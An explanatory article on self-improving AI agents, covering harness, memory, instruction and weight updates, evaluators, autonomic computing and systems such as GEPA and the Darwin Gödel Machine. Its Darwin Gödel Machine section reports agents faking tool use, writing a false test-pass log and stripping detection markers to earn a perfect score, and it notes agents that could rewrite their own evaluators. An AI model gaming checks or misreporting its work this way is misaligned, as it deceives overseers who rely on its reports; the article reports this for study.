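# Self-optimising AI systems that operate other computers: how they work, what they automate and how workplaces oversee them

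## What makes an AI system self-optimising and connected?

A self-optimising AI system is software, built around a language model, that uses the results of its own work to make lasting changes to its later behaviour. Many of these systems are also connected, which means they work through other computers to do things like read a mailbox, search a database, fill in a supplier's web form or send a payment instruction to a bank. Like any software, one system can repeat the same long process thousands of times a month with little human help.

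These properties can occur separately. A spam filter that retrains every night changes itself but affects nothing outside the mailbox, while a payroll program pays thousands of people through the banking system without changing its own rules. When a system has both properties, an ordinary mistake does more harm, because a bad rule adopted on Monday can cause several hundred wrong payments by Friday. Agent traffic is already heavy. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* reports more than 11 million calls a day on Agentforce, the company's platform for business agents, though that figure counts calls, not finished pieces of work.

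In an illustrative example with invented figures, a company's accounts department receives 20,000 supplier invoices a month, and an AI agent takes each one through about 12 steps. The agent opens the email, extracts the amounts and due date, looks up the supplier in the company's register and checks that the invoice hasn't already been paid. It then finds the purchase order, compares prices and quantities, and checks the warehouse's delivery record. If something doesn't match, it writes to the supplier and reads the reply. Finally, it assigns an accounting code, schedules the payment and files a record. This adds up to roughly 240,000 steps a month across half a dozen other systems, and no accounts department would read a log that long.

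### Model, agent, harness and evaluator

The language model is the part of the system that reads and writes text. It cannot open a purchase order on its own. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve the word "agent" for a model that runs in a loop, observing a situation, choosing an action and seeing the result until it meets a stopping condition. The action is usually a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something, such as fetch an order by its number.

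The harness is everything around the model that makes this loop possible: the instructions, tools, memory, control code, and skills, which are stored written procedures that the agent can load and reuse. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites evaluations that ran one model in several production harnesses. In these evaluations, the model's typical failures, such as stopping before it had tested its work or repeating a failed command, depended on the harness rather than the model family. A company can therefore improve an agent considerably without changing the model.

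*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and Σ is the harness, which the paper calls the scaffold. A separate quantity, X, holds whatever the agent is working with at the moment, such as the invoice, a half-finished plan or the supplier's last reply. X changes at every step and normally disappears when the task ends.

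An agent that reads a supplier's explanation and corrects an amount has adapted, but only in X, so it starts the next invoice unchanged. Self-improvement, as Ren and colleagues use the term, requires an update that lasts beyond the task. In shortened form, the update is A′ = U(A, E), where E is what the agent has produced by running (outcomes, critiques, proposed edits), U is the rule that turns this into a change, and A′ is the configuration with which the next task begins. The change may be to θ or Σ, and people or the system itself may still undo it later. At the invoice company, only Σ changes. This is the common case because, as Salesforce notes, most businesses leave the retraining of a leading model to its provider.

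The system also needs an evaluator to decide whether A′ is better than A. The evaluator may be a test suite, a rule, a business measure, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues include it in their definition of self-improvement because "better" has no meaning until an evaluator defines it. An evaluator makes an improvement loop possible: the system acts, the evaluator scores the result, something proposes a change, a test compares the old version with the new one, and the change is kept or discarded.

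Shah and Kathrotia describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent does its task turn by turn. The outer loop runs over many finished tasks and has four stages: diagnosing recurring failures, proposing edits to the harness, validating the edits and deploying those that pass. They also state the aim as an optimisation problem, which is to find the harness h with the highest expected score R, subject to a ceiling on running cost and a gate that rejects any candidate that does worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks.

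The score R, which decides whether a rewrite of the harness h is kept, comes from outside h. Shah and Kathrotia want it in read-only storage that the agent cannot reach. The harness also contains its own checks, which the agent runs before it declares a task finished, and the loop may rewrite those. At the invoice company, the agent's arithmetic check on a total is part of the harness, while the auditor's list of correct payments is, or at least should be, outside it.

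### One invoice, three designs

Suppose that a supplier starts to list freight as a separate line, which adds £40 to a £1,000 order.

A fixed script follows a rule that a programmer wrote, such as paying an invoice if its total is within 1 per cent of the order. If an invoice is 4 per cent over, the script sends it to a clerk, and it will do the same every month until somebody changes the rule. This is tedious, but anyone can read the rule, and the script always handles the same invoice the same way.

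An agent that never changes handles the first invoice better. It finds the freight line, looks up the order's terms, asks the supplier for confirmation and schedules the payment. But it retains nothing for the next invoice, so it writes to the supplier again and may even reach a different answer, because a language model's output can vary from run to run. A clerk's correction helps only with the invoice being corrected. Engineers at Warp, which makes software tools for programmers, had this problem with their code-review agent. They concluded that the root cause was the loss of feedback at the end of each session, according to Segner (2026) in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*. Salesforce describes this second design as common, with businesses deploying agents much like static applications and specialists patching them by hand. Salesforce sells the alternative, so its account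 of how badly the patching goes deserves some caution.

The agent that revises itself handles the first freight invoices the same way. But at the end of the month, the outer loop goes through the logs and finds 300 queries about freight, nearly all with the same outcome. It drafts a new instruction to accept a separate freight charge when the order's terms say the buyer pays for freight. It tests the instruction on 500 old invoices with known correct answers and keeps it because the results are good. From then on, the agent pays these invoices without writing to anyone.

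If the draft had left out the clause about the order's terms, the agent would pay freight that the company didn't owe, quickly and every time. The test would reveal the error only if the 500 old invoices included some where the supplier should have borne the cost.

### An older idea: autonomic computing

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed computer systems that would manage themselves. He called the idea "autonomic computing", after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious attention. That October, IBM warned in a manifesto that computer systems were becoming too complex for skilled staff to install, tune and maintain. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) explained that under IBM's approach administrators would state high-level goals and the systems would manage themselves.

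Self-management had four aspects. Self-configuration meant that components would install and connect themselves. Self-healing meant that the system would find and repair its own faults, and self-protection meant that it would defend itself against attacks and cascading failures. The fourth aspect, self-optimisation, addressed the difficulty of tuning complex systems. Large databases had hundreds of settings that few people understood, and tuning one subsystem could disrupt the rest. An autonomic system would monitor its settings, experiment with them and keep looking for ways to run faster or more cheaply.

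In the control cycle that article describes, an "autonomic manager" manages an ordinary resource, such as a database. It monitors the resource, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, using a shared body of knowledge throughout. The outer loop of a present-day agent has much the same structure. The agent monitors logs, analyses failures, plans an edit and executes a deployment.

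Kephart and Chess use an accounting system as their example. It installs an upgrade of five software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to its old version. A diagnostic component then works out from log files which module caused the trouble and sends a report to a software developer, who repairs it. Today's self-revising agents also draft the repair, which this founding vision left to a person.

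IBM expected to reach self-managing systems in stages, from systems that collect information, through systems that advise, to systems that make lower-level decisions themselves. Early products mostly advised. Lohman (2004), in *A DB2 That Manages Itself?*, listed an index advisor, a configuration advisor and a health advisor as the autonomic features already in IBM's DB2 database. White, Hanson and colleagues went further in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, trying many of their ideas about the four properties in two prototype systems. *ALTK Evolve*, a current IBM tool, applies the idea to language-model agents. It extracts general guidelines from the records of past runs and supplies the relevant ones when a similar task comes up.

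A written instruction can change almost anything an agent does, including how it treats a supplier or when it asks for help, whereas a database setting has a known meaning and a limited range. This makes a warning from Kephart and Chess more important. When they proposed self-managing systems, they said these would reduce human error in general but greatly magnify the errors people made in specifying goals, which would also be hard to trace.

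### What improves, and who checks

Vendors and researchers now use "self-improving" for everything from a chatbot that rereads its draft to a system that designs other AI systems. Chen and colleagues classify these systems using two questions, one of which is what the system improves. That question has four possible answers.

| What improves | What this would mean at the invoice company | Papers in the survey |
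|---|---|---|
| Behaviour during use | Better outputs, instructions, memory or skills for the agent | 393 |
| The model, through training | New model parameters, learned from the agent's own past work | 340 |
| The evaluator | A better test of whether a payment was right | 318 |
| The research process | Better methods for building such agents at all | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

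The other question is who validates the improvement, which the survey calls the degree of loop closure. A clerk might read and approve every new instruction before it takes effect ("human-in-the-loop"), or automatic tests might score the changes while the accounts manager audits outcomes and controls what goes live ("human-on-the-loop"). In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review. The degree can be a setting that the customer controls. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for patterns in an agent's past sessions and updates its memory. The customer chooses whether the updates take effect automatically or wait for review.

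Most of the research falls in the middle, with automatic scoring and human audit. I would not rely heavily on the exact proportions, and the survey doesn't either.

The corpus is a sample that favours recent work, and a single annotator made and corrected the classifications. The corpus covers what happens inside the leading AI companies only where they choose to publish it.

The scheme also has a gap, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Neither question covers whether the objective is a good one. If the invoice company scores its agent on the share of invoices it clears without human contact, the company can use the scheme to record what changed and who checked the change against that score, but not that the score was a poor choice.

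### Bounded and open-ended improvement

The survey's main distinction is whether a system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself. In bounded improvement it does, so people can measure the gains, and the process tends to settle down because any given test leaves limited room for improvement. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external evaluator. Nothing then guarantees that the process converges, or that version 50 is better than version 1 by any standard version 1's builders would accept.

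*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a bounded system in which a model proposes limited edits to its own harness while the model, the evaluator and the benchmark stay the same. The paper explicitly disclaims open-ended self-improvement. Chen and colleagues describe a far less bounded research system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves agents together with their evaluators because a fixed test may stop being valid as the agents improve.

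Some work falls between the two. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) has one frozen model both do the tasks and rewrite the harness. Because the rewriting runs on that same harness, each edit also changes the system that makes the edits. The paper calls this setting close to recursive self-improvement. Part of the machinery changes, but benchmark scores and grader outputs still guide it from outside. The word "recursive" has no settled use here. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses it for a research process applied to itself, and says it is unclear how well existing loops of this sort improve the efficiency of frontier AI research.

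Workplace products mostly belong on the bounded side, even when they are labelled "self-evolving". OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a guide for developers, builds an agent that summarises sections of a drug-approval document. Four preset graders score each summary: one checks for the chemical names, one measures length, one compares the wording with the original, and one is another model with a marking guide. The loop rewrites the agent's instructions until the combined score passes a target such as 0.8. If the score is still below the target after a set number of attempts, such as ten, the loop alerts the engineers. *Self-Improving Agents with CoCo*, Reini and Botwick's guide from the data company Snowflake, describes a similar cycle of scoring the agent on built-in metrics, analysing its failures, rewriting its instructions and scoring it again. At Warp, people evaluate the work. One skill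 does the work, and a second reads people's comments on it and proposes a small edit to the first. Segner reports that a person approves the edit before it takes effect.

This makes commercial sense. A business buys an agent to cut costs or errors that it has already defined, and it can show that a change helped only if it measures the same thing before and after. Mukesh Bansal, who runs the AI vendor NuPlay AI, made a related point in the Hindustan Times: a system that changes itself does not necessarily get better, and buyers learn more from asking what the system can change, on what evidence and with whose approval than from the label. Four vendors' descriptions may not represent the whole market, though, and a company could build a less restrained system without publishing a guide to it.

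A bounded system can still be unsupervised, since a closed loop with a fixed evaluator is bounded even if nobody reviews what it changes. The boundary can also move without much notice. Salesforce calls its own loop recursive self-improvement, although the business owner sets the measures of success and the model's parameters stay frozen. But the company lists evaluators and permission sets among the parts around the model that can change. The loop is still held to an outside standard if people revise those evaluators, but if the optimising software is allowed to revise them on its own, the invoice agent could rewrite the test of a correct payment along with its instructions for making one.

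## How does an AI system change its own behaviour?

An agent can change in at least six places, from the draft it is working on to the numbers inside its model. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a model θ plus a harness Σ = (p, m, T, g). The harness consists of instructions p, memory m, tools T and control logic g, which sets things such as the order of steps and the limits on what the agent may do.

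Written out for round t, with Aₜ as the agent's configuration and Eₜ as the evidence from its own runs, their update rule is:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; Eₜ)

U takes in every earlier configuration as well as the latest one, so it can return to an old version and continue from there. The system triggers the update by supplying evidence from its own work, but a separate program may carry out the change. For θ, a training program usually adjusts the model, using the agent's past work as training data. For Σ, the agent can make the change directly by editing its instructions or code with the same kind of tools that it uses for its work.

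| What changes | What the system stores | Can a person read it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Nothing after the task ends | Only if the logs keep it | No need |
| Memory | Short notes about past tasks | Yes, one at a time | Delete the note |
| Instructions | Text that the model reads on every task | Yes | Restore the old text |
| Skill | A named procedure, often with code | Mostly, though the code needs a programmer | Remove it or restore the old version |
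| Harness code | Edited program files | A programmer can | Restore the old files |
| Model weights | Billions of changed numbers | No | Reload the old model |

The table orders the changes roughly from shortest-lived to longest-lasting, with exceptions. A note in memory can remain through several versions of the instructions. Chen and colleagues also describe test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during use to suit a single query or session.

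### Drafts and memory

To improve a draft, the agent criticises it and rewrites it. Chen and colleagues trace this routine to two systems from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion. Models are unreliable critics of their own work, so many newer systems use an outside check where one exists. For example, when a database returns an error message, the agent corrects the query that caused it.

If the invoice agent notices a wrong order number in an email and fixes it before sending, Chen and colleagues count this as self-improvement because the output gets better. Ren and colleagues' stricter definition excludes it.

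The lesson lasts only if something saves it. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory that does this without a human marking the agent's work. The memory starts empty. When a task arrives, the system finds the most similar past tasks and adds the notes from them to the agent's instructions. After the agent does the task, a language model reads the record and judges whether the agent succeeded, with no correct answer to compare against. The system then writes notes on strategies that worked, if the agent succeeded, or pitfalls to avoid, if it failed, and adds them to the memory.

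Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and content. After processing a few freight invoices, the invoice agent might have a note titled "Freight on a separate line", with the description "Check who pays for freight before querying the total". The content would be a few sentences on where to find the order's terms.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as shops and forums. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent's success rate rose from 40.5 per cent without memory to 48.8 per cent, and the average number of steps fell from 9.7 to 8.3. An older method that stores raw records of past runs reached 42.1 per cent, and one that stores only successful routines reached 44.1 per cent. The gain over these methods is moderate, but it appeared with all three models tested. When the agent attempted each task five times and the system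 compared the attempts before writing its notes, the success rate rose to 51.8 per cent.

A manager can read notes like these without technical training, but few would read 4,000 of them. Deleting a note is easy in principle, but *ReasoningBank* keeps its storage simple by design and only ever adds notes, so a company that copied the design would have to build deletion itself. After deleting a bad note, the company would also have to check the later ones, since the agent may have written some of them while following it. If the judging model wrongly labels a failed run a success, the error goes into memory as recommended practice.

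### Instructions

A standing instruction reaches the model every time, but a note reaches it only when the search finds it. People who build agents usually improve instructions by reading failed runs and rewriting the text. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates this work. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto, because the method creates new versions of a prompt from old ones and uses a rule from multi-objective optimisation to choose which old ones to build on.

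The user supplies an agent, a set of example tasks, a scoring rule and a budget of trial runs. GEPA divides the examples into one set for learning and another for choosing between versions. It then repeats a cycle until the budget runs out. It picks a version of the agent from its pool, runs it on a few learning examples and records the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads this record, works out which part of the instructions caused the trouble and rewrites that part. GEPA runs the new version on the same few examples. If the average score improves, GEPA adds the new version to the pool and scores it on the second set; otherwise, it discards it. At the end, it returns the version with the best average on the second set.

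A search that always uses the best version so far as the parent for the next rewrite tends to get stuck on one idea. GEPA instead finds the versions that score highest on each example. It drops any version that another matches or beats on every example, then picks a parent at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more examples. At the invoice company, this rule would keep the version that handles foreign currency best, even if its average score was mediocre, and later versions could build on it. In a comparison on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always choosing the best version raised it by 6.1.

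The instructions GEPA writes are long and specific. One of the test systems answers questions that need facts from several documents. Its second search originally had a one-sentence instruction to write a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's version fills most of a page. According to it, the first search usually covers only one part of the question, and the model should look for what is missing. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

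Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. Across six tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 runs per task. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs, though it did better on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38 per cent against GEPA's 32. The instructions GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also transferred to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company, improving its score by 9 points.

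Anyone can read a changed instruction, but they may not be able to tell what effect it will have. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA in reverse to search for instructions that made GPT-5 Mini worse at mathematics without contradicting the task. The prompt it found specifies the right answer format, but also includes statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is over 6,650 kilometres long and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. The model's success rate fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because it began to print the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer. A reviewer would probably have thought the prompt untidy, but few would have predicted that it would make the model fail so often.

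### Skills

A skill is somewhere between an instruction and a program. An early and influential example of an agent that learns skills is Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft in 2023. It learned routines by writing small programs and kept the ones that worked in a library, each with a description of what it did. When a similar task came up, Voyager could retrieve the program and use it as part of a new one. The library grew as the agent played, but the method for adding to it stayed the same. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that agents of this type do not rewrite the mechanism that improves them.

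Later systems apply the idea to software work. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* discusses related work including Live-SWE-agent, which starts with only a command line and writes new tools for itself while it solves a programming task. Shah and Kathrotia describe HarnessBank, which keeps a library of past code changes and matches them to the kinds of failure they address. When a failure recurs, it retrieves and combines old changes, then checks that the new code ran and that the results improved. Without this check, a change that never ran could get the credit for a lucky result. Turbo Harness, another system in their comparison, trains a small model to choose a custom change for each task as it arrives, so the agent has no single current version to inspect.

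Ren and colleagues define a skill as a named, reusable update to the agent. The system may store it as a tool, a written workflow, a memory entry, control logic or even model weights, but they put more weight on what the skill acts on. At the invoice company, a skill that matches a freight charge to an order acts on the invoice. A skill that reviews the month's queries and drafts new rules acts on the agent itself, as does the skill at Warp that reads people's comments and edits another skill. If the agent can also revise its rule-drafting skill, it can change how it improves itself as well as how it works.

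Removing a skill is simple unless other skills depend on it. A company that deletes the freight-matching procedure may find that its month-end procedure used it, so the company needs a record of which skills depend on others.

### Harness code

A model can ignore an instruction to check its work before finishing, but harness code can enforce the check. A few lines of code can run it whenever the agent tries to stop and send the agent back to work if the check fails. In an example from *Self-Harness*, the original agent finished a task without producing the required answer file. After its harness was edited, the agent produced the file and verified it.

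Shah and Kathrotia divide the editable code into four parts. One manages what the model sees, including how the system shortens a long history. Another controls the agent's turns and breaks repetitive loops. The other two handle the tools and the final checks. A fault in one part often shows up in another, which makes diagnosis difficult. For example, if the system drops an order's terms while shortening the history, the invoice agent will seem to be handling freight badly.

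A loop should therefore check whether the code caused a failure before editing it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest comparing the model's conclusion with what actually happened. Suppose the invoice agent correctly concludes that the company owes the freight, but the accounting system rejects the payment because a tool sends the date in the wrong format. The fault is in the harness, and editing it should help. If the tools work and the order's terms remain in the model's context, but the agent still misreads them on every attempt, the fault is in the model and the loop should leave the code alone.

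This distinction is less clear in practice, because adding text to the harness can fill some gaps in a model's knowledge. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD chip. On average, the programs used 4 per cent of the chip's vector-processing capacity. Whenever a program failed, GEPA looked up relevant passages in technical manuals and added the lessons to the instructions. The average rose to about 31 per cent, with no change to the model's weights.

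How much of its own code an agent may edit depends on the design. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* describes an agent that can edit all the source code of its harness, the software that runs it, including its instructions and the code for its tools. The harness runs on top of a fixed layer that calls the model, executes commands and records the entire run.

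### One freight rule in three places

In the invoice example, the agent learned to accept a freight charge without querying it when the order's terms require the buyer to pay it. The system could store this rule as a memory note, an instruction or code.

If the change is stored as a memory note, it takes effect without anyone planning it. A supplier confirms a charge, the system writes a note, and the agent finds it when processing a similar invoice. But the search may miss the note if the new invoice says "carriage" or "delivery surcharge", and then the agent writes to the supplier as before. Even if the search finds the note, the model may give it little weight. The company would see fewer queries, but it couldn't predict which invoices would still produce one.

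If the change is written as an instruction, it is one sentence that the model processes with each of the 20,000 invoices, including the great majority that have no freight line. The accounts manager can read and correct it without help. But the model still has to interpret the instruction, and may treat a "handling fee" as freight on Tuesday but not on Wednesday.

If the change is made in code, it goes into the tool that compares invoices with orders. If the order record has "buyer" in the field for freight terms, the tool subtracts the freight charge before it compares the totals. The tool treats the same invoice the same way every time, and the model no longer makes the decision. But the manager needs a programmer to explain the change, and the code covers only the cases that its author thought of. If older orders have nothing in that field and the code treats a blank as "buyer", the company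 will pay freight on every one of them. The log will show a successful match each time, with no reasoning that might make a reader suspicious.

The company can reverse each change by deleting the note, restoring the old sentence or restoring the old code, but this won't recover money already paid out.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes an ideal program that rewrites itself. It adopts a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward, and every part of it is open to change, including the part that searches for proofs. In practice, nobody can prove that a new tool will make a language-model agent more useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test and borrowed the idea of a branching population from evolution. The model stays fixed and only the harness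 code changes. The method works as follows:

1. Start an archive with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files.
2. Choose a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
3. Have the parent read the logs of its own test, propose one new feature and build it into a copy of its own code.
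4. Test the child on 10 programming problems. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. If it then solves over 40 per cent and is among the two best agents in the archive, extend the test to 200.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it, and return to step 2.

Most improvement loops discard a version that scores worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues kept such versions because they sometimes contain ideas that become useful later. The ancestors of their best agent included two, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive of earlier versions and always built on the latest working one, the agents improved less. They also improved less when the original agent made all the edits, which suggests that the later agents had become better at editing.

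On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software, the system's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The system came up with fairly ordinary improvements, such as viewing a file by line rather than all at once, replacing an exact piece of text, and making several attempts at a problem and using a model to choose the best. These changes also helped a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

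These 2025 scores are out of date. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that solved 78.3 per cent of a 60-problem subset, though it used a different model. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The gap between 20 and 50 per cent is still informative, because both agents used the same model and had access to any answers it had memorised. But the 50 per cent score is weak evidence of how well the final agent could program.

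Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* also describes a clear case of reward hacking in the project. Some agents falsely claimed to have used tools. One wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed a set of tests, then later read the log and took the result as real. The researchers then gave the system a new score to optimise, which used special markers in the agent's output to detect these false claims. In many cases, the system found a real solution, but in some it removed the markers, although the researchers had told it not to. At least one such version got a perfect score because the false claims could not be detected without the markers. The researchers found this by looking through the archive, which records every change and which agent made it.

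The agents can't change how the archive works or how the system chooses parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, also let the agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Which version should have descendants?

Zhang and colleagues openly assume that an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks should also get better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on this assumption. If it is right, the system can use test scores to choose parents.

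Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own test performance only weakly predicts its longer-term capacity for self-improvement, which they judge by how well its descendants do. Earlier methods use test performance to guide their search, and the correlations between their signals and this capacity were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. A high-scoring agent can have poor descendants, for example if its last edit made its code hard to extend.

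Their alternative is to judge an agent by its whole family. They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology, and estimate the agent's promise as the share of tests that the clade has passed:

promise = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

In an invented example, agent P passes 30 of 60 tests, and its five children pass 75 of 300 in total. Agent Q passes 24 of 60, and its children pass 150 of 300. P has the better score, at 50 per cent to Q's 40. But P's clade, meaning P and its children together, has passed 105 of 360 tests, or 29 per cent, while Q's has passed 174 of 360, or 48 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose Q as the next parent. It chooses partly at random, using a method called Thompson sampling, so that a clade with few test results can still be selected.

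With this estimate, the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.63. The new method also tests agents one problem at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing. On a 60-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified, its best agent scored 56.7 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for the better of two earlier methods. That is a difference of only two problems, so the evidence about prediction and the saving of more than half the computing time are more interesting than the score. The estimate is limited for new agents, which have no descendants, so the system can judge them only by their own scores.

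If a company keeps old versions of its agent, it makes sense to use the one with the best monthly results, but another version may be easier to improve.

### Model weights

The most lasting change is to the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the result, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In GRPO, the method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, the model makes several attempts at the same task. The training program then makes attempts like those that scored above the group's average more likely, and attempts like the rest less likely.

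A company whose product has many users can use their reactions as the score for training. Cursor, which makes a code editor that suggests changes as a programmer types, has trained its suggestion model on which suggestions users accept and which they reject. The scoring rule also affects when the model makes a suggestion. Suppose, for example, that an accepted suggestion scores 3 points, a rejected one scores −1 and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average. This is positive only when p is above one quarter, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion when the chance is lower, without anyone writing an instruction about when to interrupt.

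Training of this kind works best on data from the current version of the model, because older data reflects behaviour the model may no longer have. The provider therefore releases an updated model, collects reactions to it during ordinary use, trains again and releases the next one. Ren and colleagues state more formally that the agent's behaviour determines the data that will shape its later behaviour. If a model stops making some kind of suggestion, the provider gets no further evidence on whether users would have liked it.

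This would be difficult for the invoice company because it may not discover a wrong freight payment until an audit, if at all, whereas a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds. The company would also need a lot of invoices. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs for each task, which is more than the company's invoices for a month.

Nobody can read a change to the weights the way a manager reads a note or an instruction. The company can only test the new model and compare its behaviour with the old one's, including on work unrelated to the training, since changes to the weights can affect everything the model does. Reloading the old weights restores the old model, but it also discards everything useful the model learned in that round of training, because no dependable method can remove a single lesson. If the model belongs to an outside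 provider, the company can go back only while the provider keeps the old version available.

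## When does self-optimisation make a system better, and when worse?

An improvement loop keeps the changes that its evaluator scores highly, so the system gets better if high scores go with good work. Otherwise, it can get worse while its scores rise, whether it stores its changes as notes, instructions or model weights. Across the papers they surveyed, Chen and colleagues observed that every loop substitutes some signal for human judgement and can improve the system only as far as that signal is reliable. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, so the evidence for it comes from individual experiments.

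### Evaluators from strongest to weakest

Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers highest. A program that checks mathematical proofs accepts only valid ones, so a loop that relies on it can run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement. Tests rank second, as they are reliable for the cases they cover, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

Models that judge other models' work come third. According to the survey, an early study found that such judges agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. A loop makes these biases more harmful because it searches for whatever scores well. Research on learned scoring models found that optimising against their scores raises true quality at first, then lowers it. A model's assessment of its own work comes last, whether it is a confidence rating,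 a written review or agreement among several of its answers.

| Evaluator | What it could be at the invoice company | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule or formal check | The lines on an invoice must add up to the total | It covers only what somebody has stated exactly |
| Test with known answers | Old invoices for which an auditor has confirmed the correct payment | It misses kinds of invoice that the test set lacks |
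| Another model's judgement | A second model reads the file on each payment and marks it | It has biases that the loop can exploit |
| The model's opinion of itself | The agent rates its own confidence in the payment | It repeats the errors in the work |

The last row is the weakest because the same model makes the mistake and looks for it. An agent that misreads "carriage" as a product name will probably misread it again when it checks the payment. The survey cites a study by Tan and colleagues of models trained on rewards linked to their own confidence. Confident mistakes earned too much reward, so training reinforced the errors the models made most confidently.

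The ranking is mostly about accuracy, but an accurate measure can still reward the wrong thing. For example, the number of invoices cleared without human contact also goes up when the agent pays a wrong invoice without asking anyone.

A strong evaluator doesn't guarantee progress either. In a study by Lin that the survey describes, models were trained on programming tasks graded by a genuine pass-or-fail test. Their success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The test was sound, so the cause lay in the training process.

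### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

The best-known evidence against self-criticism is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023), which reported that models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning, and that trying could make their answers worse. A model that reviews its answer without feedback has no new information, so it may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

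Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. Chen and colleagues describe research that found unaided review still helps somewhat when a model checks explicit constraints. The invoice agent can probably check whether its email includes the order number, even if it can't check whether it has read a contract correctly. Another system, ThinkTwice, trains a model to solve problems and revise its solutions, with the same right-or-wrong reward for both. The trained model may then correct itself without help, but it learned to do so from outside feedback.

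One experiment suggests that even a little outside checking can make a big difference when models revise their own work. *The Mirror Loop* put models from three providers through ten rounds of self-criticism. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent over the rounds, as the models mostly reworded what they had. After a single verification step in the third round, the revisions began to change more again. The study measured how much the text changed, not whether the answers became more accurate.

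Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B with four ways of using extra computing time on a question, in 34 configurations. In self-consistency, the model answers several times and the most common answer wins. In self-refinement, it revises its own answer. In debate, several copies of the model read each other's answers and revise their own. In a mixture of agents, several copies write drafts, further layers of copies combine them, and a final copy writes the answer.

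On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, a single step-by-step answer was right 64.3 per cent of the time. At their best settings, self-consistency reached 68.7 per cent, debate 70.0 and mixture of agents 71.4. The largest gain, 7.1 points, took about 20 times the computing time, but about five times was enough for most of it. Self-refinement scored below the single answer throughout, consistent with Huang and colleagues' result.

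Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the ranking of the top methods is less certain than the failure of self-refinement. Wunderlich and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer and may be better at finding their own mistakes.

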